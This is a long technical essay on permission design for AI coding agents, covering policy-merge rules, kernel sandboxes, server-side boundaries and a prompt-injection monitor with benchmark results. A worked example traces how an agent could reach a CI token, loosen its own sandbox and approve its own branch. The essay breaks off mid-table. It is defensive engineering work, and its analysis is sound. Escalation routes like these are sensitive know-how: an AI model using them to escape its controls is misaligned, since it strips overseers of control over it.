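The safety question is whether any sequence of commands can put a particular right into a cell that did not have it. Harrison and colleagues proved that this question is undecidable, meaning no algorithm can answer it correctly for every system. Their proof uses the table to imitate a Turing machine, a mathematical model of a computer that reads and writes symbols on a tape. Each subject stands for one square of the tape. The subject's rights to itself record the symbol in that square and, if the machine is reading the square, the machine's current state. Each command carries out one step of the machine, and the right being tested for appears only if the machine reaches its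 final state. Mathematicians already knew that no algorithm can predict for every machine whether it will reach that state, so none can answer the safety question for every system.

If nobody can create new subjects or objects, the question becomes decidable, but answering it may still take impractically long. Harrison and colleagues also found an algorithm for systems in which each command makes only one change to the table, but they considered these systems too restricted to be realistic, since even creating a file and recording its owner takes two changes. *The Foundational work of Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Revisited*, by Tripunitara and Li, later identified an error in the proof about how hard this restricted case is.

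People can still prove that a particular design is safe, despite the undecidability result. Harrison and colleagues compare this to grammars for programming languages. No algorithm can tell whether any given grammar is ambiguous, but people still write grammars and prove that they are unambiguous. Harrison and colleagues also recommend removing "reliable" subjects from the table before the test, because otherwise the answer would be "unsafe" whenever a trusted owner could give away a right. Deleting the arrows that need an independent authorisation serves the same purpose in the authority graph.

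Some models give up flexibility to make the question easy. Jones, Lipton and Snyder (1976), in *A Linear time algorithm for deciding security*, observed that simple protection rules can interact in extremely complex ways, which informal arguments often overlook. Their work belongs to a line of research on the take-grant model, in which permissions form a graph that changes by four rules:

- **Take:** a party with the "take" right over another node can acquire any right that node has.
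- **Grant:** a party with the "grant" right over another node can give it any right the party has.
- **Create:** a party can create a new node and have any rights over it.
- **Remove:** a party can give up its own rights.

Bishop explains in *Theft of Information in the Take-Grant Protection Model* that an algorithm can decide whether one party can ever obtain a given right, in time proportional to the size of the graph, even though parties can create any number of nodes. Dacier and Deswarte write in *Privilege Graph* that the take-grant model fits practical systems badly because it cannot restrict which rights a party passes on. They propose a graph whose nodes are sets of privileges, with an arrow from one set to another wherever anyone who gets the first can also get the second, so that checking safety means looking for a path.

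Designers of agent permissions should keep the rules for changing rights simple enough to check. If a harness calculates permissions by running a script that the agent can edit, the designer would have to predict the output of an arbitrary program to know which policies the agent could reach. A short, fixed list of possible changes, each with a named party who can make it, avoids this problem. It also helps if a new agent can never have more rights than the agent that created it. Bishop notes that safety is decidable for a class of systems with this limit, provided that the types of party cannot create each other in a circle.

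*Lingering Authority* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) describes PORTICO, a research monitor for coding agents that uses a contract written before the task to list every temporary permission the agent could receive. The agent can request a listed permission but cannot add one to the list, and only the monitor can change which permissions are active. A reviewer can therefore read every possible expansion of the agent's permissions in advance. This guarantee assumes that every tool call passes through the monitor, so the reviewer still needs the authority graph to check whether the agent could reach the contract or the monitor by another route.

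The graph search avoids undecidability by treating every arrow as one the agent can use and anything the agent creates as part of the agent. It may therefore report a route that some condition would block in practice, but it will not miss a route made of arrows on the list.

### A worked inventory

Suppose a small company runs a coding agent on its developers' laptops. The agent can write anywhere in the project folder. It has its own account on the code host, the service that stores the company's repositories, and can push branches there but cannot merge or approve them. After each push, a continuous-integration (CI) job builds and tests the branch on a server. On the laptops, all project code runs inside the sandbox, whether the agent or the developer starts it. The five parties are the agent, the developer, the CI job, the administrator and the harness's vendor.

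| Control | What sets its value | Who can write that directly |
|---|---|---|
| Which commands need approval | Managed settings | Administrator, CI job |
| Which files the sandbox opens up | Managed settings | Administrator, CI job |
| Check that runs before each command | Script in the developer's home folder | Developer |
| Harness program | Files in the developer's home folder | Developer, vendor |
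| Whether a merge needs a person's approval | Rule on the code host | Administrator |
| What the agent's account can do | Role on the code host | Administrator |

The CI job is in the table because it can change the managed settings on every laptop. Each laptop copies them daily from a company server, which accepts new settings from anyone with a publishing token. The settings template is in the project's repository. When a developer changes it and a colleague approves the merge, the CI job uses the token to publish the new version.

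The agent cannot write any of the six controls directly, but it can still change controls through indirect routes. A reviewer who checked only this table would miss those routes and approve the design. Each row below depends on the one before it.

| What the agent gains | How | Controls it can now change |
|---|---|---|
| Powers of the CI job | It edits the build script and pushes a branch, and the job runs the script | None yet |
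| Managed settings | The job has the publishing token | Approval rules, sandbox limits |
| Developer's home folder | The new sandbox limits open it up | Command check, harness program |
| Developer's login for the code host | The home folder contains it | None, but the agent can approve its own branch |

The agent can change the sandbox limits through the CI job, even though only the administrator and a company server can write them directly. The job runs whatever build script is in the branch, and the agent can edit that script like any other project file. The job is supposed to publish settings only after a merge, but the company wrote that condition into the job's steps and left the publishing token available on every branch, so a script the agent has edited can use the token before a merge.

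The two controls on the code host keep their values because the developer's login lacks the administrator's powers. The agent can still get around the merge rule by using the login to give the approval it requires. Another pass adds no controls, so the search ends.

These routes all depend on the arrow from the CI job to the publishing token, so deleting that arrow blocks them. Forbidding the agent to edit the build script would not be enough, because the job also runs the project's tests and source code.

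Another option is to make a person start each job. GitHub does this by default when its Copilot agent pushes changes, because the workflows (its name for CI jobs) may have access to secrets. GitHub's *Optionally skip approval for Copilot coding agent Actions workflows* (2026) acknowledges that waiting for approval slows testing. The person also has to notice a hostile line in any file the job runs. GitHub tells reviewers to be especially alert to changes in workflow files, but in this example the workflow file would not change.

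To close this route, the administrator moves the settings template to a separate repository that the agent's account cannot access. Only the publishing job there gets the token, and that job runs no project code. The administrator also has to replace the old token, because an earlier job could have copied it.

This arrangement is less convenient for developers. Until now, a developer who needed the sandbox to open another folder could change the template in the same branch as the code, with only a colleague's review. After the change, the developer has to make a separate request and wait for the administrator. The inconvenience seems reasonable because few projects need new sandbox limits often, while the agent pushes branches all day.

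VERGIL's *Permission Model* documents tools that restrict coding agents through four layers on the developer's machine. It acknowledges that an agent with permission to write files can remove all four, and it treats GitHub's own permissions as the actual security boundary. The agent's GitHub account cannot merge or approve changes. However, VERGIL's tools can use the human's account for some release work, so the boundary also depends on keeping the agent from using that account's token for anything else.

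### How the list goes wrong

The search misses any route whose source is not on the list, and people tend to list the files they can see. A settings file that does not exist yet can matter just as much, as the Claude Code sandbox flaw showed. The designer can find such files by recording which files each program tries to open. A missing access list can matter too. Govindavajhala and Appel point out that Windows XP allows any access to a file that has none.

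Environment variables are harder to spot because a program inherits them from the program that started it. A value may have been set several programs earlier and may not appear in any configuration file. Some variables determine which settings file a program reads or which helper it runs, so anyone who can set them has a route to the control. VERGIL's innermost layer accepts a commit only if a particular variable is present. Its own commit tool normally sets that variable, but the check passes whichever program set it. VERGIL presents this layer as protection against mistakes, which it adequately provides. In the graph, an environment variable should count as writable by every program that can start the one that reads it.

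Two inventories that are each correct for one agent can become incomplete when the agents work in the same project. Suppose one agent can edit files but has no network access, while another can use the network and follows instructions in the project's files. The first agent can use the network by writing instructions for the second. This resembles what Bishop calls an island in the take-grant model, a group of connected subjects in which each can obtain any right that another has. Agents that can write each other's instructions should be listed as a single node with all of their powers combined.

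New features can add routes after the review. In March 2026, GitHub let repository administrators turn off the human approval required before workflows ran on Copilot's changes. An inventory from February would have listed that approval as an independent authorisation, but one setting can now remove it. GitHub's *Bot-created pull requests can run workflows if approved* (2026) announced another route in June. Pull requests from GitHub's automation bot previously could not start workflows, but now they can if a user with write access approves.

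The company's own decisions also add arrows. AWS's *Agent identity and permission management* warns that teams often widen an agent's permissions when it hits an access error, without checking whether the access fits the agent's purpose. It also advises reviewing agents more often than human accounts, because agents' permissions can change much faster as teams add tools. Anyone who grants an agent a new permission should add the arrow to the graph and repeat the search before the permission takes effect. The search takes little time if the graph is machine-readable. Govindavajhala and Appel's program analysed a real Windows installation in under a second on 2007 computers.

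## Separating the authority to act from the authority to set policy

When a designer finds a way for the agent to change one of its own controls, the surest fix is to move that control somewhere the agent cannot write. The agent can still edit code and run tests, but someone else decides what it may do.

This separation matters more as agents get more access. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* (2026) reports that the company now routinely gives Claude enough access to take down an internal service, which it would have rejected a year earlier. Anthropic divides the risk into how likely a failure is and how much damage it could do. Better training makes failures less likely, but the possible damage depends on what the agent can access, including its own settings.

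### Six places to enforce a limit

The table compares six places where a designer can put a limit.

| Where the limit sits | What the agent would have to control to defeat it | Setup | Lost function |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model's instructions | Its own next tool call | A sentence of text | Almost none |
| The harness | The harness's settings or program files, or a tool that the rules miss | A set of rules | Time spent on approval prompts |
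| The operating system | The rules behind the sandbox, the program that starts it, or a flaw in the system's core | A sandbox for each operating system | Downloads, and tools that write outside the project |
| Another user account | Administrator rights, the owner's login, or a file that the owner's programs run | A new account and shared file permissions | The owner's logins and personal tools |
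| A virtual machine | A flaw in the virtual machine software, or a shared folder or credential that leads out | A copy of the working environment | Tools that run only on the host |
| The remote service | An account there that can change the rules | A separate account for the agent | Actions that the agent's account may not perform |

The agent can defeat an instruction by requesting the forbidden call. The harness checks the call, and this check can be quite specific because the harness receives the tool's name and arguments, which give it more information about the action than most outer layers have. For example, GitLab's *Agent tool governance* describes a beta feature that classifies an agent's tools by whether they read, write or delete, and applies rules for the user's role before a tool runs. But on a developer's machine, the commands that a harness starts can usually change the harness's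 own files. Frequent approval prompts also become less effective because, as NVIDIA warns, users get used to approving risky actions without reviewing them.

An operating-system sandbox also covers every program that a command starts, but it removes more functionality. OpenAI's *Inside the Codex sandbox* explains the tradeoffs of Codex's default limits. Commands can write inside the project, except in certain folders, such as those that hold Git's data and Codex's settings. They can read most of the disk because compilers and build tools need files from many places, so they may also be able to read an API key stored outside the project. They have no network access, which prevents direct uploads but also blocks dependency downloads. The agent could still alter the project's copy of a code formatter, which the user's editor might later run outside the sandbox.

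The amount of setup required depends on the operating system. *Inside the Codex Windows Sandbox* (2026) reports that before Codex had a Windows sandbox, Windows users had to approve nearly every command or grant full access. OpenAI wanted its first prototype to work without administrator rights, but the production version uses dedicated user accounts and firewall rules.

If the agent runs under its own user account, ordinary file permissions can stop its commands from changing the owner's settings. Thoughtworks' *So, you want to run OpenClaw?* recommends running OpenClaw on a dedicated cloud virtual machine or a separate computer, or at the very least under a separate account. The separation is weaker if both accounts work on the same project, because the owner may run a build script that the agent has edited. Someone also has to set permissions on new files so that both accounts can use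 them. The agent loses access to the owner's saved logins, which is inconvenient but also one of the main benefits.

A virtual machine has its own kernel, the core of an operating system, so a flaw in that kernel does not by itself expose the host. OpenAI chose not to use virtual machines for Codex's local sandbox. Many developers customize their laptops and change the setup whenever they like, and reproducing it in a container, a lighter form of isolation, can take considerable work. Some workflows also depend on tools that run on the host.

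A virtual machine does not protect a policy stored in the same machine as the agent. OpenClaw makes this point about agents in which one process holds both the credentials and the shell, because putting that process in a virtual machine still leaves the two inside the same boundary. The project is promoting its own design, which separates a trusted gateway from untrusted execution, but the argument is sound. GitHub faced the same problem on the virtual machines that run its automation jobs. GitHub's *Under the hood* (2026) explains that all components of a job on these machines share one trust domain, so GitHub wanted its workflow agents to have no access to secrets.

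The remote service's rules are usually the hardest for the agent to interfere with, because they are on other people's computers. However, the service can only check the requests it receives, so a code host can refuse a merge but can't stop the agent from deleting files on the laptop.

The agent has fewer ways to interfere with controls placed further out, from the harness to the virtual machine, but less information about each action is available there. A harness can apply a rule about emailing a particular person, whereas at the edge of a virtual machine the same email is just a network request. Some of that information is available again at the remote service, which defines its own actions and can identify a request as a merge, for example. Most designs enforce controls in several of these places, so a reviewer should ask which would still hold if the agent were hostile.

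### OpenAI's persistent agents

Persistent agents keep running between tasks, often with standing access to accounts, so nobody can watch everything they do. In *Securing persistent agents like OpenClaw at OpenAI*, OpenAI describes combining trusted control-plane services, Codex sandboxing, automatic review, agent identity and observability (the ability to see what the agents did).

The control-plane services matter most for separating the two kinds of authority. If a service on another machine holds the policy, an agent that takes over its own sandbox still cannot change the rules by editing a local copy. However, the service is trustworthy only if the agent cannot use the service's administrator accounts or write anything the service accepts as configuration. The company server in the worked inventory was on a separate machine but failed this test because a job that ran the agent's code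 had the publishing token.

Giving the agent its own identity lets a service apply different rules to the agent and the person it works for. It also lets an investigator see from the logs which of them acted. For its own use of Codex, OpenAI uses managed configuration, network policies and logs designed for agents.

Automatic review offers a weaker guarantee. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes a separate agent that approves or denies actions that would cross the sandbox boundary. In the paper's illustrative snapshot of 10,000 actions, 720 needed review and the reviewer denied seven. The reviewer is still a model, and an attacker may have influenced the material it reads, so the reviewer should have no power to change the policy.

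### VERGIL's server-side boundary

VERGIL is a much smaller project and is unusually explicit about which of its protections it relies on. It calls the cooperative agent Vergil and the adversarial one Mimir. On the developer's machine, Claude Code's permission rules block direct use of Git and GitHub's command-line program, so the agent has to use wrapper programs that check each operation against a list. Hooks in Claude Code and Git back up these checks. VERGIL describes all these layers as "behavioral constraints, not security boundaries".

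VERGIL places the real boundary on GitHub's servers, where the agent's account is an outside collaborator with write access. GitHub refuses the account's merges and blocks it from the administrator's settings and from private repositories it hasn't been invited to. Branch rules also require another account's approval before a merge.

According to VERGIL's developers, if Mimir bypassed every local layer, GitHub would still refuse the merge, but it would accept a direct push or a new pull request that the local rules would have blocked. The project would also lose its checks on the format of commits and pull requests, and nothing on the server would stop Mimir from deleting local files.

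VERGIL keeps the local layers because most failures are mistakes, and the wrappers catch many of them. The wrappers also log the agent's operations, so a gap in the log is a warning sign. This arrangement seems reasonable for a team that mainly worries about bad code entering a shared repository. A team that also needs to protect secrets or unfinished work on the laptop would also need a sandbox or a virtual machine.

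### KAIROS: a monitor at the isolation boundary

KAIROS, the monitor that Hempel and colleagues place at the edge of a virtual machine, works with an unmodified agent. The agent's only outside connections are the project folder, the network and the user's terminal, and all three pass through the monitor. The operator deploys the monitor and writes its policy, while the principal gives the agent its tasks. One person can be both operator and principal, but the agent is neither.

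The monitor can release, refuse or defer each file change and network request. It refuses anything that an explicit rule forbids. It releases an action if the destination is cleared to receive the data and the values that control the action, such as a recipient or a web address, match values from a source the operator trusts. It defers everything else. A deferred file change goes into a copy that only the agent sees, and a deferred request waits while the agent continues with a placeholder reply. If the agent needs the real reply, the decision has to come before the request is sent.

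A second model, or a person, later decides whether to release the deferred actions. Hempel and colleagues illustrate the benefit of deferring with a setup guide that leads the agent to install a Git hook. Refusing all such hooks would break legitimate setups, so the monitor holds the change and lets the agent continue. When the agent commits, the hook runs and tries to send out a private key, but the policy blocks the attempt. The reviewer now has evidence that the hook is malicious and discards it.

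The reviewer has to read untrusted content, so an attacker could try to persuade it. The reviewer can therefore decide only deferred actions, and it cannot overturn a refusal. If its answer is unreadable or the call to it fails, the monitor treats that as a refusal.

Hempel and colleagues tested KAIROS on AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 ordinary tasks and 629 cases in which the agent reads a planted instruction. The table shows results with GPT-4.1 as the agent. Progent checks tool calls against a policy that a model derives from the task. CaMeL has a model generate a program from the task, then runs that program under rules about where data may flow.

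| Defence | Attacks that succeeded | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47.0% | 82.7% |
| Repeating the user's task after untrusted text | 44.6% | 87.6% |
| Progent | 11.5% | 78.2% |
| CaMeL | 0.2% | 38.0% |
| KAIROS | 2.7% | 85.1% |

The policy allowed 83% of actions in ordinary runs without consulting the reviewer. When Hempel and colleagues made the monitor refuse every action it would have deferred to the reviewer, the attack rate did not measurably change, but the agent completed only 42.7% of ordinary tasks. The written policy therefore provided nearly all the measured security, and the reviewer made the system usable.

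KAIROS performed less well on harder tests. On AgentDyn, where tasks are open-ended and the agent has to discover the steps as it works, KAIROS reduced the attack success rate to 1.7%, from the 37.8% that the benchmark's developers reported without a defence. But agents under attack completed only 37.1% of their tasks, compared with 55.5% without a defence. On AutoDojo, where an attacker rewrites each injection over six rounds, 8.8% of attacks succeeded. The successful attacks exploited tasks in which the user had told the agent to follow a document, so the reviewer treated the document's instructions as authorised.

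The delays were small, about 1.9 milliseconds per file operation and 1.2 milliseconds per network request. The reviewer increased token use, the amount of text the models process, by 17.7% in ordinary runs and 33.6% under attack.

The attack results measure the monitor's decisions but not the isolation of the virtual machine, including whether an agent could escape it. The benchmarks simulate their tools, so Hempel and colleagues connected the policy and reviewer through an adapter. They ran each configuration once, and their adaptive attacker could see only whether an attack had succeeded. The system logs traffic to the model's provider but lets it through unchecked, so an operator also has to trust that provider.

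### Combining settings from several sources

An enforcement point often reads policy from several sources, such as company, user and project files. If the agent can edit a file that overrides the others, protecting them achieves little.

Many programs read their settings files in order, and each new value replaces the previous one. This works well for preferences such as font size, where the most local choice should prevail. For permissions, it means that the project's file, which the agent can often edit, overrides the others.

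A safer method permits an action only if every source allows it and no source prohibits it. Write Aᵢ for the actions that source i allows and Pᵢ for those it prohibits. With n sources, the permitted actions are

A = (A₁ ∩ A₂ ∩ … ∩ Aₙ) \ (P₁ ∪ P₂ ∪ … ∪ Pₙ)

The agent may take an action only if every source allows it and none prohibits it. If the company allows writing to the project and a temporary folder, and the project's file allows writing to the project and the user's home folder, the agent can write only to the project. Adding a source can remove permitted actions but never add any, so a lower source cannot loosen the policy.

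Settings with more than two outcomes need an order of strictness. If one source allows a command, another requires approval and a third forbids it, the command is forbidden. For a numerical cap, the lowest value applies. Some settings, such as the address of a logging server, have no stricter option, so the designer has to choose which source sets them.

If a source omits a setting, the omission should mean that the source adds no restriction. If it meant that the source allowed nothing, an empty project file would stop all work. But a setting that every source omits would then be unrestricted, contrary to the fail-safe default that Saltzer and Schroeder recommended. The administrator's policy or the harness's defaults should therefore give a value for every setting that affects security.

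The formula has one important limitation. An agent cannot loosen the policy by adding a source, but it may be able to do so by deleting a restriction from an existing one. Suppose the company allows network access but the user's file prohibits it. If the agent can edit that file, it can restore its own network access. Let F be the set of actions that the formula permits when it includes only the sources the agent cannot change. Whatever the agent does to the other sources,

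A ⊆ F

An agent that can edit settings can give itself the widest policy that those edits can produce, so any restriction that people depend on has to be in a source that the agent cannot change.

### Codex's rules in practice

OpenAI's *Managed configuration* distinguishes between requirements, which users cannot override, and managed defaults, which only set starting values. A user can change a default during a session, but Codex restores it the next time it starts. An administrator who needs to enforce a limit has to use a requirement.

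The table shows how a company's requirements apply under OpenAI's documented rules. The approval policy `on-request` lets Codex ask the user for approval, while `never` turns such requests off.

| Setting | Company's requirement | User's setting | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sandbox mode | Read-only or workspace-write | Full access | A permitted mode, with a notice |
| Sandbox mode | Read-only or workspace-write | Read-only | Read-only |
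| Approval policy | `on-request` | `never` | `on-request`, with a notice |
| Pushing code with Git | Prompt | Allow | Prompt |
| Deleting files with `rm` | Prompt | Forbidden | Forbidden |

When a user asks for a forbidden mode, Codex falls back to a compatible value and notifies the user, who can keep working and knows why the setting had no effect. When command rules conflict, Codex applies the most restrictive decision. An administrator's requirement can only forbid a command or make Codex prompt before running it, so it cannot cancel a user's stricter rule.

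Requirements can also prohibit reading certain files. Codex then rules out full-access mode, because it needs a sandbox to enforce the prohibition. On native Windows, however, only the harness enforces it, so the prohibition applies to Codex's direct file tools, but shell commands can still read the files.

Codex checks for requirements in OpenAI's cloud service, then in a Mac's device-management settings, then in a file in a system folder. For each setting, it uses the value from the first layer that has one, rather than allowing only what every layer allows. If the cloud layer allows read-only and workspace-write but the system file allows only read-only, the user can still choose workspace-write. This does not give the agent any new power to edit policy, but an administrator who tightened the system file might wrongly believe the change took effect.

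A larger gap can appear when administrators assign cloud requirements to groups. If a user matches two group rules, Codex applies only the first, without filling in missing settings from the second. In OpenAI's example, the first rule limits the sandbox to read-only mode and the second requires `on-request` approvals. A user who matches both gets the read-only sandbox but can still set approvals to `never`, unless another layer prevents it. If Codex enforced every matching rule, both restrictions would apply.

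In this example, the sandbox still limits the damage. If the first rule had covered only approvals, the sandbox mode would have been unconstrained instead, and the user could have chosen full access. Administrators can avoid this by including every important setting in each group's rule. They can also put a baseline in the system file, because lower layers fill in settings that the cloud layer leaves blank.

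Codex can also choose the permitted sandbox modes by host name, so that development servers have looser limits than laptops. OpenAI warns administrators not to treat a matching name as proof of a device's identity. If the agent could rename the machine, it might give itself the looser policy.

### Merges that can loosen a policy

Codex's newer permission profiles do not follow the tighten-only rule. OpenAI's *Permissions* describes the feature as a beta and gives an example in which an organisation's file and a user's file each add a folder to the same profile. Both folders count as part of the workspace, so the user has widened the organisation's profile. A denial overrides a permission for the same path, but a permission for a more specific path can reopen part of a denied folder. If any active layer uses the older sandbox setting, Codex ignores the default profile.

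When administrators deliver managed settings to Claude Code in several ways, by default it uses the highest-ranked source that contains any policy setting and ignores most settings in the others, according to Anthropic. One unrelated setting in the cloud console can therefore displace most of the policy in a machine's own file. Claude Code shows no warning, although its status command lists the sources it skipped.

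Administrators can configure Claude Code to merge settings from multiple policy sources. Settings that lock a restriction then take the strictest value, but most lists are combined, including lists of allowed actions. Combining lists is right for prohibitions but wrong for permissions, so one generic merge function cannot handle both safely. Anthropic advises merging only when administrators control every lower-priority source. Claude Code leaves a user-editable part of the Windows registry out of the merge and reads it only when no administrator's policy is present.

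Administrators can also split one policy across several files in a managed folder. If two files set the same single value, the one from the last file in alphabetical order applies. This rule is safer here than for project files because the folder is in a protected system directory. But one team can still accidentally undo another's restriction by how it names a file.

In Mistral's coding agent, Vibe, a project's configuration can grant tool permissions once the user trusts the folder, so trusting a folder also authorises any looser policy that its configuration sets. Mistral therefore tells users to review the configuration as they would any other code.

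### The owner's right to override

Some owners may expect to be able to override anything on their own machines, which is a good reason to give them a way to change the policy. The target property allows this, since the owner can still authorise a looser policy. It does not justify giving the agent the same power, because someone who asks an agent to fix a test has not also asked it to decide what else it may do.

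The two kinds of authority are hard to separate when the agent and the owner share a user account. The operating system normally bases file permissions on the account, so it treats a change the owner makes in a text editor the same as one the agent makes with a command. Blocking the agent from changing a setting therefore also blocks the owner. A sandbox can restore some of the distinction by limiting only the agent's processes. Separate accounts do so more generally, and the owner can keep full control of the machine.

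The same person can set the policy and assign the task, as in KAIROS, provided that policy changes come through a channel the agent cannot use. VERGIL has a simple form of this. If the wrapper refuses a Git operation that the agent needs, the agent explains why it needs it, and the human can type the command directly into Claude Code's prompt. This overrides the restriction once and leaves the policy unchanged. Like VERGIL's other local layers, this mechanism assumes a cooperative agent.

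Two accounts provide little separation if the agent can become an administrator without a password or use a browser already signed in to the management console. The owner's override should require something the agent cannot access, such as a password it cannot capture or confirmation on another device.

An employer may have legitimate reasons to restrict both the employee and the agent on a work laptop. But if it only wants to restrict the agent, it can give the agent a separate account with fewer rights and leave the employee's account unchanged.

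People who work alone still have to switch accounts or enter a password whenever they change a rule. If this happens several times a day, they will be tempted to loosen the policy permanently. The initial limits should therefore allow the agent's routine work.

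## Fixing the policy for the length of a session

If the initial limits cover the agent's routine work, there is little reason to let them change while it runs. Designers often call a fixed policy like this "immutable", but they can mean any of three things.

A policy is fixed in the weakest sense when the agent cannot change it but other people can at any time, as with a settings file that belongs to another user account. This prevents the agent from loosening its own limits, whether by mistake, by choice or because of prompt injection. A user can still loosen them for the agent, perhaps because it has failed at the same step four times and asks for wider access.

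In the strictest version of this design, nobody can change the policy until the session ends. A frustrated user cannot loosen it, and neither can an intruder who gets into the administrator's console. An investigator who reads the log later also knows that one policy covered the whole session. But an administrator who discovers a leak during the session cannot tighten the policy, so the design needs a way to stop the session, and the agent must not be able to block it.

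The third kind of policy can be tightened during a session but not loosened. It prevents loosening just as the strictest kind does, but still lets an administrator add restrictions in an emergency. Even the agent can be allowed to tighten the policy, although an attacker who steers the agent could use that power to stop the agent from working. Nobody can undo a mistaken restriction without a restart.

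### Kernel limits that only tighten

Operating systems already offer limits of the third kind. The table covers three from Linux and two from OpenBSD, a Unix-like system known for its focus on security. On both systems, a process starts another program by copying itself, and the copy then replaces its program with the new one. An agent with a shell does this constantly, so a limit has to stay in force through both steps.

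| Mechanism | What it fixes | When it locks | What child processes get |
|---|---|---|---|
| `no_new_privs` (Linux) | Starting a program cannot add privileges | When a process sets the bit | The same bit, through both steps |
| seccomp filter (Linux) | Which system calls (requests to the kernel) a process can make | When a process installs the filter | All of the parent's filters, through both steps |
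| Landlock (Linux) | Access to files, TCP ports and some communication between processes | When a process applies the rules to itself | The same rules, through both steps |
| `pledge` (OpenBSD) | Broad groups of operations, such as reading files or using the network | At each call, which can only give up groups | The same limits in a copy, but a new program gets a separate list, or no limits if the parent set no list |
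| `unveil` (OpenBSD) | Which paths a process can see and what it can do there | At a final locking call | The same limits in a copy, but a new program keeps them only if the parent set a `pledge` list for new programs |

Programs such as sudo run with their owner's privileges, whoever starts them. Once a process sets the `no_new_privs` bit, such programs start without the extra privileges. The Linux kernel documentation's *No New Privileges Flag* explains why this is useful for sandboxing. Linux does not let ordinary users change a process's root folder, because a privileged program started from that process could then read a fake password file. Seccomp filters and Landlock rules carry a similar danger, since a well-chosen restriction might turn a privileged program into a confused deputy. Linux therefore requires an ordinary process to set `no_new_privs` before applying either. According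 to the Linux man-pages' *PR SET NO NEW PRIVS* (2026), Linux has shown the bit in each process's status file since version 4.10, so a reviewer can check it there.

A seccomp filter can check a system call's number and raw arguments, but it cannot read the file name that an argument points to. It can therefore block a type of call entirely, but not just for particular files. A process can add more filters later, and the kernel then applies the strictest result that any of them returns.

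Landlock restricts a process's access to files. The Linux kernel documentation's *Landlock* page says that a process can add restrictions but cannot remove its policy. ManKier's *landlock* manual page says that files the process opened before the policy took effect are exempt. The program that launches the agent should therefore close any files the agent does not need before applying the policy.

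OpenBSD's `pledge` and `unveil` mainly suit programs that confine themselves. A developer who knows that a program has finished reading its configuration can then give up file access, and OpenBSD kills the process if it tries to read a file after that. An agent that starts arbitrary programs can escape `pledge` by running another program unless the launcher sets the separate list for new programs. `unveil` becomes a tighten-only limit only after the locking call, because earlier calls can reveal more paths.

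### The harness can still start a looser process

These locks bind a process and its descendants, but not the harness that started it. A harness usually runs outside the sandbox and creates a new sandbox for each command, so it can give the next command wider limits without breaking any lock. Claude Code's option to retry a command outside the sandbox works this way.

The kernel often doesn't lock network rules either. According to Anthropic's *Configure the sandboxed Bash tool*, a proxy outside Claude Code's sandbox decides which domains a command can reach, and the user can approve a new domain when a command first needs it. The user can therefore widen a running command's network access, even though the kernel keeps its file limits fixed.

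The harness can fix the policy for a whole session by reading it once at the start, keeping it in memory and offering no way to reload it. This is only as strong as the protection on the harness's own memory and program files. A stronger option is to put the harness inside a sandbox too. Anthropic publishes its sandbox as a separate package that can wrap the entire Claude Code process. The outer sandbox has to allow whatever the harness needs, including a connection to the model's provider, so it will be looser than the one around each command. But it also covers the built-in file tools and MCP servers, which the command sandbox does not, and its limits still hold if there is a mistake in the harness.

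### Protecting the configuration paths

A kernel lock protects the loaded policy, but the policy's files also need protection, or the agent can edit them to change the next session's policy. OpenAI explains that Codex's sandbox keeps some folders read-only inside a writable project, including .git and .codex. The .git folder holds Git's hooks, which are commands that Git runs at events such as a commit, and .codex holds Codex's project settings.

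According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, Codex protects everything under these folders, including new files. In a Git worktree, .git is a small file that points to the real data folder, and Codex makes both read-only. However, the documentation describes protection for .codex and a third folder, .agents, only when they exist as directories.

A missing folder needs separate treatment because there is nothing yet to make read-only. A missing file caused the flaw in Claude Code's Linux sandbox (CVE-2026-25725). On Linux, Codex's sandbox can mount the null device over the first missing part of a protected path, which stops the agent from creating anything there. On most systems, the launcher can use a simpler method and create an empty folder, then lock it before the agent starts.

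Different operating systems need different tools for the same rule. Landlock grants access to whole folder trees, so it can't easily make one folder read-only inside a writable project. Codex uses read-only mounts for this on Linux. InfoQ (2026) reports that OpenAI's first Windows version protected Git's data with access control lists, which record who can use each file or folder.

Making all of .git read-only prevents commits, since Git has to write there to record them. For worktrees, Claude Code's sandbox lets commands write to the repository's shared Git folder, so commits work, but denies writes to the hooks folder and Git's configuration file. This is more convenient, but the list of denials would have to change if Git started running programs from a third place in that folder.

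Fixed policy files help only if the harness loads them, and every other source of policy, before the model sees text from the repository, the web or a tool. After that, the agent may be following a stranger's instructions. Codex's cloud version uses a similar order. Its setup phase can use the network and any configured secrets to install software. Codex then removes the secrets and starts the agent, by default without network access.

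GitLab's agent platform reads a project's agent configuration file only from the default branch, so an agent's edit to that file on its own branch has no effect until someone merges it. The file can also name a script that runs before the agent starts, which is a good reason to review changes to it more carefully than changes to ordinary code.

### Sandlock

*Sandlock* (Wang and Zheng, 2026) describes a Linux sandbox that can tighten a running process's limits. The sandbox needs no administrator rights, which matters on company laptops where developers often have none. Wang works for Multikernel Technologies, which publishes the software.

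Sandlock gives the kernel every rule that can be decided before the program starts. Landlock limits files, TCP ports and signals to other processes, and seccomp blocks dangerous system calls. Other rules depend on a value known only at run time, such as the server a program is trying to reach. For these rules, the kernel pauses the system call and passes it to a supervisor, a process outside the sandbox. The supervisor copies the server's address, checks the copy and uses that copy to make the connection. If it checked the address and then let the original call continue, another thread could swap in a different address after the check.

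The harness can also supply a function that the supervisor calls at certain events. For example, a command might install packages, which requires the network, and then run the project's tests, which should not have it. When the test program starts, the function can cut off the network for the rest of the run without restarting anything. Wang and Zheng warn that a program's name is only a signal, because hostile code can rename a tool. If the function misses the signal, the starting policy stays in force, so it must be acceptable on its own. The function must also be stored where the agent cannot edit it.

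Wang and Zheng measured Sandlock's overhead on one workstation with a six-core processor. Sandlock added about 5 milliseconds to the start of a trivial command, and the whole command ran about 44 times faster than in Docker, a common container system. The database server Redis handled 75,200 write requests per second inside the sandbox and 75,500 outside it, a difference within the normal variation between runs. A round trip for network messages that went through the supervisor took 55 microseconds instead of 20, which is negligible compared with the time taken by a call to a language model.

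There is less evidence on security. Sandlock passed ten checks, such as blocking reads of a file outside the permitted folders. These checks confirm that the rules apply, but they do not include a serious attempt to escape. Sandlock needs Linux 6.12 or later and will not start on an older kernel, which is better than running with weaker limits without anyone noticing.

### One session, from lock to restart

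Suppose a developer asks an agent to upgrade a library. Policy A lets the agent write to the project and download from a package registry. Nobody remembered that some of the tests need a database on another machine.

| Time | Event | Policy |
|---|---|---|
| 9:00 | The harness loads the policy from a folder that the agent cannot write to | A |
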